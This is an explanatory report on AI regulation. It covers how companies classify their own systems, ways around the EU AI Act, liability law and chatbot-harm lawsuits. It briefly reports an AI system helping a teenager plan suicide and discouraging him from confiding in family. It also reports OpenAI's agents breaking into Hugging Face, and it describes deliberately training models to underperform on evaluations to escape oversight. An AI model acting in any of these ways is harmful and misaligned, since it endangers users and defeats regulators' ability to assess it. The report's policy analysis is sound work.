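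The EU's ban on nudification systems is instead based on the harm. It covers an unguarded image generator whether the generator is part of a social network or a separate app, so it avoids the question about categories that stopped Ofcom. The ban took effect eleven months after the Grok scandal began, which was no faster than California's companion law. It helps that legislators could describe the forbidden output precisely. They would find it much harder to describe a conversation that slowly isolates a teenager.

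When a feature determines which rules apply, companies can also have a reason to leave it out. Under current British law, a company that connects its chatbot to the web takes on duties that a rival without search avoids, although the connected chatbot may be better at finding a crisis line or correcting its own mistakes. There is no sign that companies have removed search for this reason, and the planned regulations would reduce the incentive to do so. A duty that applied to both chatbots from the start would not have created that incentive.

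These changes help the patient with the rash least. Bad medical advice is usually lawful, so Britain's new duties would not cover it, and California's law concerns a different danger. The DSA covers risks to public health, which might lead OpenAI to examine the medical answers that ChatGPT finds by searching. To go further, device regulators would have to treat any chatbot that can give medical advice as if it were intended to, and almost every general chatbot would then be a medical device.

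## How reliably do companies classify their own systems?

Most functional laws let companies classify their own systems, and officials check some of the classifications afterwards. The European Commission took ten months to decide that ChatGPT was a search engine. It can spend that long on a very large service because there are few of them, but no regulator could do so for every hiring tool or credit score on the market. Companies also start out knowing more than regulators about how their systems work and what they are selling them for.

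Companies have a financial incentive to place their systems in a less regulated category. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 per cent to development costs. A lighter category also spares a company from documenting its system's weaknesses in records that a rejected applicant's lawyer might later obtain. However, cautious companies sometimes follow rules they could have avoided, and some customers prefer vendors that follow them.

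Classification can be hard even for someone with nothing to gain from the answer. In 2023 appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft AI Act. It judged 18 per cent high-risk and 42 per cent not high-risk, and could not clearly place the other 40 per cent. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent, whereas the Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent.

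Those figures are out of date, because legislators later rewrote the classification rules and the Commission's draft guidelines address many of the doubtful cases. They also reflect one organisation's reading of the rules. A better test would give the same system descriptions to several lawyers separately and count how often they agree. If they often disagreed, the categories would be too unclear for even honest companies to apply reliably.

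### New York's hiring law

No provider has yet had to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties, so the best record of self-classification comes from New York City. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that uses techniques such as machine learning or statistical modelling to score, classify or recommend job candidates. The law applies only if the employer uses the software to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. These employers must have the software independently audited every year, post a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the tool.

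The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If the tool passes 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a convention in American employment law called the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it posts the figure, though it may be breaking other discrimination laws.

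The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the rules that define "substantially assist or replace". A tool meets the definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The department's first proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to NYSSCPA (2024), New York State's society of accountants.

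An employer might shortlist people on three criteria: the tool's score, their experience, and a recruiter's opinion of their CV. If the score counts for 40 per cent and the others for 30 each, the employer needs an audit. It can avoid the audit by cutting the score's weight to 30 per cent and raising the weight of the recruiter's opinion to 40, even though the score may still decide many close cases.

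Applicants cannot see these weights, and an employer may never have written them down. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law by researchers at Cornell University and the research group Data & Society, points out that two employers using the same model can have different legal duties. The AI Act avoids this for ranking tools because it treats a vendor's product as high-risk no matter how closely each recruiter follows its rankings.

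### What a missing audit can prove

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The researchers caution that this may not be mass disobedience. An employer without a posted audit may not use a hiring tool at all, or may have decided that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough to count. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers had given up their tools because of the law. An employer may also send its notice by email after someone applies, which the students would not have seen because they did not submit applications. Other explanations would be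 breaches, such as an employer not knowing about the law, or paying for an audit and keeping it private. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 267 employers the law applied to, so the compliance rate is unknown. The 14 audits would mean that 70 per cent complied if the law applied to only 20 employers, but 7 per cent if it applied to 200. The sample also consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

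The researchers also emailed the employers. Only 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Another used hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Employers that knew they were breaking the law had little reason to answer, so the replies are weak evidence about the employers that did not reply.

A few public statements are stronger evidence that employers misclassified their tools. Some employers told job seekers that they did not rely solely on automated tools, apparently to explain why the law did not apply to them. But the law can also cover an employer that considers other factors, for example if it gives a tool's score the most weight. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

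The published audits may also show better results than audits in general. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios are below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The researchers also know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

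Withholding a bad audit can make financial sense. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a year of one continuing violation. The researchers note that a federal discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. Local Law 144 therefore gives employers with the worst results the strongest reason to decide that it does not cover them.

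Missing audits show that the law has not given applicants the information it was meant to provide, but not how many employers broke it or whether hiring in New York has become fairer.

### Could officials find out?

Officials are in a better position than students because they can demand records, but for the first two years they hardly tried. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department responsible. The city told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC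 Promises Improvements*.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems, including some with the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors. But Timko and Schmidt note that all 32 had published audits, so the department was checking only employers that had already accepted that the law applied to them. An employer that had wrongly decided it was exempt would not have been reviewed.

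The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a way to find violators without them.

Complaints are a poor guide to how reliably companies classify their systems, because an applicant who gets no notice rarely knows that software scored her, let alone how much weight the score carried. *Null Compliance* describes the department as lacking the power to investigate on its own initiative. The comptroller concluded that it had this power but rarely used it, a problem that a new statute would not fix.

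This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities, and he can issue subpoenas. Law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but the department could subpoena an employer's shortlisting criteria and answer the question that the Cornell students could not.

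### Colorado's changing test

Colorado's legislators chose a wider test than New York's. Their AI Act of 2024 applied to a system that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision", such as whom to hire. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. A hiring tool's score did not have to outweigh the recruiter's opinion, so an employer could not have avoided the Act just by cutting the score's weight from 40 to 30 per cent.

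No company had to apply this test. Legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026 after heavy criticism from industry. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April during a legal challenge. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by xAI, the maker of Grok, could delay the replacement too.

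Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, keeps the phrase "consequential decision" but covers technology that a company uses to "materially influence" one. The law firm ZwillGen explains that the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

The 2024 test depended on what an output could do, which a company can usually judge before using a system, while the new test depends on what the output did. A recruiter who sees a ranking and then reads all forty CVs may say she would have picked the same five anyway, and nobody can easily show otherwise. A court might still find the ranking sufficient because the law names ranking as a form of influence. Colorado's attorney general must write rules by January, but Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* describes these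 as clarifying the disclosure duties, so they may not settle the question.

Companies will have less reason to argue that they are exempt from the new law, because its duties are lighter. It drops risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, as Morrison Foerster (2026) explains. It relies mainly on notices to consumers and disclosures after an unfavourable decision. Applicants also gain less from being covered. Legislators who want strong duties have to expect companies to try harder to avoid them, and have to pay for more checking.

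### Ways around the AI Act's categories

Yew and colleagues have tried to predict how companies will respond to the AI Act through "avoision", conduct that complies with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They count only moves that would save a company money, and sort them by whether the company is trying to stay outside the Act, use an exemption, or end up in a less regulated category.

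A company could try to stay outside the Act by putting a person between the AI and the decision, then arguing that the system has no autonomy. It could also pass the AI's output through a simple program with fixed rules and describe the whole product as ordinary software, which Yew and colleagues call "reverse AI washing". A company outside the EU could have its staff read the output and make the decision there, so that arguably only a human decision enters the EU.

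The argument about autonomy looks weak for a ranking tool, because Article 3 lists recommendations among the outputs of an AI system, and a person normally considers a recommendation before deciding. The argument about operating abroad is harder to dismiss. A recital extends the Act to output that a provider or deployer intends for use in the EU, but a company could still claim that its staff produced the decision.

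A company has fewer opportunities to use exemptions for a hiring tool. The open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems. The scientific research exemption covers only systems developed and used solely for research. A company could still do commercially useful work under it, and Yew and colleagues expect some datasets built for research to end up in products.

The most promising way for a company to reduce its duties under the Act is to present its product as belonging to a different category. Yew and colleagues give the example of an education company that presents its product as a general-purpose model, with education as only one of its many uses. The product might reach the same schools and have the same effect on pupils, but the Act's duties for models are lighter than those for high-risk systems.

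Presenting a product as a general-purpose model is a less effective way to avoid high-risk classification than it first appears, because a school uses a system built on the model, and the Act still classifies that system by its intended purpose. Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, which did not exist when Yew and colleagues wrote, would be an obstacle to advertising the product for every use. The company would have a better chance if it consistently excluded exam marking from the product's stated uses and left teachers to use it for marking anyway, which is harder for regulators to prevent.

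That approach may also shift the provider's duties to a customer who uses the product for an excluded high-risk purpose, so the provider gains by being "unimaginative" about what customers will do. Customers can try to avoid those duties by adapting a high-risk system with written instructions instead of training it further. They can then argue that they have not substantially modified the system, even if the effect is much the same.

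Developers of large models can also try to stay below the threshold for systemic risk by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, publishing only the test results that make a model look less capable, or training a model to perform badly on certain tests. Yew and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests. The comparison suggests that deliberately misleading a regulator would be evasion even if the Act's wording allowed it.

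Nearly all of this is prediction. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was little documented avoidance of the AI Act when they wrote and that courts may reject some of these strategies. Their supporting examples come mainly from other fields, such as a car that Chrysler designed to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, likewise expects companies to split up or rebrand systems to stay below regulatory thresholds, but offers an argument without data. The New York evidence is better because it describes what employers did, though it comes from a law with much smaller fines.

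### Broader definitions, registration and reclassification

*Null Compliance* proposes removing most of employers' discretion over whether the law covers their systems. The law would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of the developer's technique or how the employer says it uses the result. Employers could no longer avoid the law by changing how much weight they give the score, and officials could settle most cases by looking at what the software displays.

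A definition that wide would include a spreadsheet that adds up marks from a typing test, so a small firm using one would have to pay for an annual audit. More employers would probably stop using their tools. The researchers note that this would reduce algorithmic bias by definition, but would not show that the people who replaced the software were any fairer. Legislators could exempt very small employers, or tools that only add up marks given by a person, though companies could then dispute what each exemption covers.

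Who does the classifying may matter as much. New York City put the duty on employers partly because a city has no power over software vendors based elsewhere. Under the AI Act, the vendor of a ranking tool classifies it once for all its customers. A mistake then affects every applicant the tool ranks, but officials have far fewer classifications to check, and the vendor can examine the model and its training data, which employers usually can't.

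Registration would help with the missing denominator. A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exception has to register its system, so officials will have a list of claims to examine. But a company that decides its product has no listed use registers nothing, and outsiders will know as little about it as the Cornell students knew about New York's employers.

Legislators could close this gap by requiring every employer that uses software to assess applicants to publish a short statement. An employer that thought the audit rule did not apply to it would have to explain why. Officials could compare the reasons across companies, and an employer known to use such software would be in breach if it published nothing. This would cost far less than an audit. Employers could still give false reasons, but officials could punish a false statement more easily than a missing one.

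Officials also need the power to overrule a company. Under Article 80 of the AI Act, an authority with good reason to think a provider has wrongly relied on an exception to the high-risk rules must evaluate the system, and can order the provider to follow those rules.

Fines deter companies more when the chance of being caught is higher. Suppose a provider saves €400,000 by misclassifying a system and would face a fine of €15 million if an authority found out. On money alone, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of that fine is above about 2.7 per cent. Small companies face lower fines, so the chance must be higher to deter them. New York's department examined 32 employers in two years, all of which had volunteered an audit, so an employer that had quietly exempted itself could reasonably have thought its chance of being caught was near zero.

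Yew and colleagues suggest that independent assessors, rather than the company that makes a system, should judge its risk. The AI Act's drafters postponed most outside assessment because they thought too few assessors had the necessary experience. New York required independent auditors, but an employer hired one only after deciding for itself that the law applied. An assessor would have to be involved earlier to catch the companies that decide wrongly.

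## How well do laws that target harm work?

When a law targets harm, companies gain much less from redescribing their products. A court that awards damages for a death does not need to know whether the chatbot was a companion, a search engine or an office assistant. But someone has to show that the harm occurred, and usually that the system caused it, and the company has to be able to pay. Long before chatbots existed, scholars worked out when those conditions are likely to hold.

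### When is it better to wait for harm?

The legal scholar Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished *rules*, whose requirements legislators set before anyone acts, from *standards*, whose requirements a court fills in afterwards. "A hiring tool must pass women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men" would be a rule. "Employers must take reasonable care not to discriminate" is a standard. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, because every company has to guess what a court would decide and the court then has to work it out.

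A rule becomes more worthwhile as the same question comes up more often. Thousands of employers rank applicants with software, and it would be wasteful for each of them to litigate how much bias is too much. A teenager confiding in a chatbot for months, however, was a new situation in 2023. Legislators would probably have written a poor rule about it in advance, but a general duty of care could at least cover it.

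Laws that target harm can be precise rules or vague standards, and so can laws that target function. A ban on sexual images of children is a precise rule about a harm, while a duty on makers of hiring tools to manage risk "appropriately" would be a vague standard about a function. So the complaint that harm-based laws are vague is often a complaint about standards rather than about targeting harm.

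The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four factors for deciding whether the state should make companies pay for accidents or tell them beforehand how to prevent them. Liability works better when companies know more than officials about the risks, and it is usually cheaper to run because courts get involved only when something goes wrong. Regulation works better when companies could not pay in full for the harm they might cause, or when their victims are unlikely to sue.

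Liability gives a company less reason to prevent harm if the company could not pay for all of it. Suppose a company's system has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm, an expected loss of $10 million a year. A precaution costing $5 million a year would remove the risk and leave society $5 million a year better off. But if the company has only $200 million in assets, a court can take no more than that. The company then expects to pay 1 per cent of $200 million, or $2 million a year, so it expects to save $3 million a year by skipping the precaution. Liability alone would make the precaution worthwhile only for a company with more than $500 million in assets.

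Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*, which Shavell covers in a later survey of accident law. Compulsory insurance can help. If the company had to insure against the full $1 billion, an insurer would charge at least $10 million a year without the precaution and much less with it, so the company would choose the precaution. But the insurer must be able to estimate the 1 per cent risk and check that the company took the precaution, which is difficult for a new technology with few past claims.

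A rich company may also skip the precaution if victims rarely sue. Suppose it could pay the whole $1 billion but has only a 40 per cent chance of facing a successful claim when harm occurs. It then expects to pay $4 million a year, which is less than the precaution costs. A court could correct for this by multiplying damages by 2.5, if it knew how many victims never came forward. For rejected job applicants, the chance of a claim is probably far below 40 per cent.

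Regulators also make mistakes. An official who cannot tell a 1 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent risk may order every company to spend $5 million, including one whose expected harm is only $1 million. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, also from 1984, Shavell concluded that either liability or regulation could work better than the other, and that using both is generally best. A required minimum makes companies take precautions even if they could not pay damages or would not be sued, and liability gives the others a reason to do more.

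Both methods assume that somebody can recognise a bad outcome. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three ways to regulate. Officials can prescribe a technology, which suits industries where companies are much alike, or set a performance target, which suits cases where they can measure the result. Where neither is true, they can make companies plan how to control their own risks. In food safety, one of the paper's examples, inspectors cannot test every piece of meat for bacteria, so the law makes factories identify where contamination could occur and control it there. The difficulty is agreeing on what counts as "good management".

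Laws that target harm should work best for images and worst for conversations. A regulator can judge an abusive image by looking at it, but bias in a ranking shows up only across many applicants, and a conversation that gradually isolates a teenager may contain no single sentence that anyone would call harmful.

### Europe's new product liability law

According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* page, the EU has let consumers claim compensation for damage from defective products since 1985 and updated the rules in 2024. The updated Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

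Under the directive, a claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer can then try to disprove it.

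A court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Functional laws therefore help people who bring harm-based claims, such as a patient whose skin-diagnosis app breached the medical device rules. The patient who asked a general chatbot about his rash has a weaker claim for damages, because the device rules probably never applied to the chatbot.

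Another difficulty for him is whether bad advice counts as a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her foot. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the advice was a service, separate from the physical paper. The new directive's recitals partly keep this distinction by stating that information is not a product. A chatbot company will argue that its answer about the rash was information, and the patient will reply that the software that produced it was defective. His argument seems stronger because a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, writes a new answer for each reader, but courts have not yet settled the question.

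The directive compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that people do not use exclusively for work. It does not cover discrimination, so the rejected applicant gets nothing. It also excludes purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries the agent causes, but not for money it loses.

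Software makers also stay liable for longer than makers of ordinary products such as kettles. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian consultant's guide for small firms, that a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as it controls the software. Chatbot companies change their models often and keep control of them after release. The law can also apply to chatbots released before the deadline, because a substantially modified product can count as a new one.

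Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent an implementing bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky. A directive does not directly create duties for private companies, so an Austrian victim may have to rely on the old law for a while. There is no evidence yet of the directive's effect anywhere, and there will be little for some years, because people first have to be injured, sue and get a judgment.

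In 2022 the Commission had also proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims under national law. It would have covered deployers as well as manufacturers. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could presume that the breach had caused the AI system's output. Claimants could also have asked for evidence about high-risk systems. The presumption would have helped the rejected applicant, who might be able to show that an employer ignored its duties but could hardly show what the software would otherwise have done with her CV.

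The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about whether to revive it. Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on amending the AI Act, replied that the Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act gives people no right to compensation, so a regulator could fine the vendor of a biased ranking tool €15 million without the applicant receiving anything.

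Supporters also want a liability law to cover testing and development. Stanciuc recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in summer 2026. The Product Liability Directive would fit such an incident poorly, because it covers products on the market and excludes property used only for business. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that the withdrawal left gaps and that it is hard to assign responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a system.

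### American lawsuits over chatbot deaths

American families have sued without waiting for new laws. Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies that October. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed.

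Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as weak age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. American courts have drawn this line for decades. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, reasoning that the ideas in a book are not a product. Conway also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

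The judge was deciding whether the case could proceed, so she had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. Causation would have been the hardest question at trial. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain between a defendant's conduct and the death, although they make exceptions where the defendant had a duty to prevent it. No jury decided that question in this case. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her claim and several others.

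A settlement compensates a family sooner than a trial would, but it sets no precedent. In Kaplow's terms, no court has given the standard its content. Other chatbot companies learn that a judge let the case go ahead and that the defendants chose to settle, but not which design choices were unreasonable.

The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California state court that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. In November 2025 OpenAI denied causing his death, arguing that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use by getting around safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help.

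In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the transcripts may help both sides. They record what the chatbot wrote and when, which is far better evidence than most families have about what influenced a child, but they do not show what the parents' son would have done without the chatbot. California law gives the parents some help, because once a claimant proves that a product's design caused an injury, the company can be required to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers.

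Other plaintiffs have since sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a product liability claim by a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt, so the court can hear from the user himself. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a fifteen-year-old. These are accusations, and their growing number does not make any one of them easier to prove.

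According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her seizure medicine. If she followed it, doctors can explain fairly directly how that could have killed her. But the schedule looks much like the advice in the mushroom book, so OpenAI has a stronger argument that it was information. Garcia's claim, by contrast, involved weak age checks, which are plainly part of a product's design but whose link to a suicide is hard to prove.

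The parents in the epilepsy case also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. This claim adds a functional rule to a lawsuit about harm, because it depends on the kind of task ChatGPT performed.

The lawsuits came only after a death, but they may have protected other users. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week after the Raines sued. Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, while still defending Garcia's case. Both changes went beyond what federal law then required. However, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025 and California passed its companion law that autumn, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the lawsuits. OpenAI and Google can afford to pay claims of this size many times over. Shavell's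 judgment-proof problem is more serious for small companies and for disasters large enough to exceed anyone's assets. Some newer statutes on AI developers address such disasters.

### Removing abusive images after publication

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent. It covers real photographs and realistic deepfakes, regardless of which tool created them. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm.

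Since May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to remove such images, and known copies of them, within 48 hours of a valid request. The person in the picture needs very little proof. On Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* page, she provides a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief good-faith statement that she did not consent to its publication. She does not have to identify who made the image, show how it was made, or prove that it injured her. If the platform misses the deadline, she can report it to the FTC, which can seek penalties.

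This is a much lighter burden than Garcia's or the Raines', and the law can reasonably keep it light because the only remedy is removal. But it also means people can abuse the procedure. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves an unlawful image up, while the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. A platform with thousands of requests and 48 hours to handle them will probably remove anything doubtful, including some legitimate journalism or lawful pornography.

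The removal duty also depends on what a service does. It covers services that mainly provide a forum for user material, and sites that regularly publish such images. It probably does not cover a chatbot that makes an abusive image and shows it only to the person who asked for it. Ofcom had the same problem in Britain when it tried to deal with the stand-alone version of Grok. Under the American Act, the person who posts the image commits a crime and the social network has to remove it, but the company whose chatbot made it may have no duty.

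The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, as the removal duty took effect. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained to the public what to do when a platform ignores a request. Both actions suggest that the agency intends to enforce the deadline. Judging the Act's effect would require knowing how many requests platforms receive, how quickly they act and how often the same image reappears elsewhere. Even if every platform complied, people could save an image during the two days allowed for removal, and classmates or coworkers may already have seen it.

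### Does the nudification ban target a harm or a function?

The EU's ban on nudification systems, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, applies at an earlier stage, when a provider puts a system on the market. It combines a functional test (whether abusive images are the system's purpose) with a harm-based test (whether they are a foreseeable and reproducible result of a design without safeguards).

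The harm-based test covers most cases, because few companies will openly advertise an illegal purpose. But the ban is less neutral about technology than it looks, because it applies only to AI systems and doesn't cover someone who makes the same picture by hand with ordinary editing software. Marketing a system without safeguards is itself the breach, so no woman has to describe to a regulator how an image harmed her.

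A regulator can check a system by trying to make it produce such an image, since the legal test is whether the result is "reproducible". Coglianese and Lazer thought this kind of measurable outcome suitable for a performance target. Testers would themselves be creating illegal material, so the recitals of the European Union's regulation protect legitimate testing of whether systems can produce child abuse images.

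It is harder to decide whether a provider's safeguards are good enough. The recitals mention cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of misuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. This test sets no precise threshold, so developers will have to guess how much reduction is sufficient. Developers who publish a model for anyone to download cannot later repair the copies. Under the recitals, what is reasonable depends partly on how a provider releases its system, but somebody determined to misuse a model will choose one that its maker can no longer control.

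Consent is another difficulty, because a realistic nude image may look exactly the same whether or not the woman in it agreed to it. For systems that companies intend to make such images, the recitals call for a way to collect and demonstrate the person's consent. The ban does not cover cartoonish depictions.

A provider that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that small and medium-sized companies face whichever figure is lower. A small nudification business with a turnover of €1 million would pay at most €70,000. Shavell's example suggests that this may not be enough, especially if the business can close and reopen under another name. An order to withdraw the app could matter more to such a business than a fine.

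The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. This probably matters less for Grok, because the Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It matters more for small apps built on another company's model, which are the most likely to be made solely for nudification.

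*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the civil society group EDRi, accepts that the ban addresses real harms but argues that legislators rushed it and ignored the AI Act's procedure for reviewing the list of prohibited practices. It also objects that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits at home. The export complaint is more serious, because an image made abroad can reach a European victim's classmates within minutes.

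Minnesota has also banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban. Masnick, who writes for the blog Techdirt, despises such apps but argues that the state wrote its ban so broadly that it is probably unconstitutional. American legislators must satisfy the First Amendment, and a ban on a tool is more likely to restrict lawful expression than a ban on publishing a particular image. The EU's drafters tried to limit this problem with the safeguards test and exceptions, and they defend the restriction on free expression as proportionate in the recitals. Whether these measures are enough will depend on the courts and on how often cautious providers refuse to generate lawful nudes.

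### Texas and the problem of proving intent

Texas chose a narrower kind of harm-based law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect in January 2026. An early version resembled Colorado's first AI Act, but legislators replaced most of its duties with bans on developing or deploying AI with harmful intent.

TRAIGA bans anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way intended to encourage suicide, violence or crime. It also bans companies from developing or deploying one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the sole intent of producing child abuse material or illegal deepfakes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, and must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation. A violation that a company cannot correct carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

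The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA) covers almost all AI systems without classifying them. A company breaks it by having a forbidden intention, even if nobody is hurt, so in principle the state could act early. In practice, few companies will have documents showing that they wanted a user to die. A company that designs a chatbot to keep teenagers talking for as long as possible may be reckless about what happens to them, but the Act requires intent. Similarly, if a hiring tool ranks every woman over fifty last, the disparity alone does not prove intent. A vendor that never tested the tool can truthfully say it did not intend to discriminate, so the Act gives careless companies no reason to check their tools for bias.

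A reasonable argument for such a law is that it leaves honest developers alone, adds almost no paperwork, and makes clear that existing crimes are still crimes when committed with software. It may also reach companies that make tools mainly for abuse. But a law that requires intent does little about accidents, and most of the injuries in the American lawsuits were allegedly accidental results of how the products were designed.

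Texas attorney general Ken Paxton used older law when he sued OpenAI in October 2026. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that the state alleges violations of its consumer protection laws. Kite's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* (2026) describes the accusation as deceptive marketing about safety and a failure to protect young users. It is easier to show that a company misled customers about safety than that it wanted them harmed.

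Ken Paxton's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks remedies well beyond compensation. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reports that the state has asked for an order blocking minors from ChatGPT and requiring a court-appointed evaluator to approve new models. If a judge granted the order, a lawsuit about past harm would create something close to a licensing system for one company without a vote in the legislature.

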